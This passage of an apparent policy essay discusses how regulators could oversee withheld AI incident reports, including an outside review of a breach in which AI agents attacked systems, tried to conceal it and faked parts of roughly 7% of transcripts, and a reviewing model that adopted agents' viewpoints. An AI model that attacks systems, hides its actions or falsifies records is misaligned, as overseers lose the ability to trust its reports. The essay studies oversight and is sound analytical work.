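Some of these checks would need changes to the law. A court could do little under SB 53, because the exemption from public-records requests covers whole incident reports. A judge could decide whether a document was an incident report, but couldn't release the incident's date and severity while keeping the method secret. To allow that, the law would have to exempt only the passages that could help an attacker.

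SB 53's whistleblower protection also has a gap, because it covers only developers' employees. It helps when a company is hiding a danger from the government, but not when the regulator has the report and does nothing. The regulator's staff are in the best position to expose this inaction, as NRC employees were at Oconee, and they would need protection when they went to legislators or an inspector general.

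The experts would have to be hard for either side to control. Kolt and colleagues want people who have expertise the government lacks, can protect secrets, and tend to look for ways a system could fail. For Report J, these might be a biologist to judge the answers and a red-teamer to try to break the fix. If the regulator chose all of them, it could leave out its critics, so a legislature or scientific academy might choose some.

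A public count of withheld reports would be the easiest check to set up and would make several of the others more effective. The entry for Report J might read: "Biology jailbreak, high severity, reported on day 0, partly fixed, withheld for 200 days." A journalist could cite that entry in a records request, and a legislator could ask about the oldest entry. The count has to show the age of each report, because readers couldn't tell from a total of five whether the regulator was withholding five new reports each month or the same five for years.

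### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to private records of the Hugging Face breach and let them publish their findings. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

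OpenAI didn't pay for the review, but it supplied computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited the reviewers back twice after they raised questions about the data. For the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

Even with the larger set, three people couldn't read everything. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the records, although agents built on that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The reviewers saw no specific case of it lying to them but couldn't rule that out. They also couldn't run the unreleased model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers didn't have access to that model either.

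METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter account with the same title, adds that the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and weren't asked to confirm its claims.

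The reviewers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response.

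The public version begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Regulators could adopt this practice. If an outside expert attached such a statement to a redacted account of Report J, readers still couldn't see the method, but they would know that someone who had seen it thought the account was fair.

METR depends on good relations with developers. The reviewers acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could refuse access next time. Another pointed out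 that OpenAI had at least let the reviewers return for more data.

The first commenter overstated the case, because the review did contain findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including that agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. But the reviewers couldn't address why the safeguard failed or whether the repair works, the two things a reader of Report J would most want to know.

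METR had obtained better terms for an earlier study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged companies to log incidents of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' work.

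A law could give outside reviewers a right of access, so they wouldn't need to worry about whether the developer would invite them back. It could also let a public body set the questions and assign disputes over redaction to someone other than the developer. To check the regulator as well, the reviewers would need access to its files, which no developer can grant.

### Should secrecy bind independent researchers?

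The METR and Redwood reviewers accepted limits on what they could publish in exchange for access. Imposing secrecy on a researcher who never asked for access is harder to justify. The nuclear rules impose it on anyone who obtains SGI. An equivalent rule for AI could bind the researcher who found the jailbreak in Report J, even if they had worked alone with an ordinary account.

The benefit of such a rule is that it would bind people who never signed an NDA. A working method for extracting weapons instructions is equally dangerous whoever publishes it, so the developer and the regulator may achieve little by keeping it secret if a stranger can legally post it online.

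In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be a serious obstacle. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

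The 1979 case suggests that a judge might accept a narrow ban on publishing a method that could help someone kill a great many people. It also shows how quickly such a ban can become pointless. A jailbreak may be only a few sentences long, another researcher may find it independently, and an American law would have little effect on someone posting it from abroad.

A broad ban could also silence useful criticism. A researcher might not know whether a finding was dangerous enough to fall under the rule until an official had rated it, and so might say nothing. A developer could use the rule to threaten someone who complained about a slow repair. Existing law is narrower because it depends on intent. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intention that they use it in a violent crime, but that doesn't prevent a researcher from warning the public about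 a faulty safeguard.

American courts are more willing to enforce secrecy that a person has agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published it without the official review he had promised to seek. An AI law would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if it bound only auditors, cleared experts and others who agree to confidentiality to see protected reports. Independent researchers could still reveal that they had found a weakness, how serious it was and how the company had responded. Any restriction on them should cover only the exact method for the most dangerous jailbreaks and should expire unless a judge renews it.

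Even a rule limited to people who receive protected reports could have a drawback. It might have bound Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 at Anthropic's request and then published the technique. She could have said she thought the government had overreacted without revealing the technique's wording. But other specialists would have had to trust her judgement, because they couldn't have examined the technique themselves.
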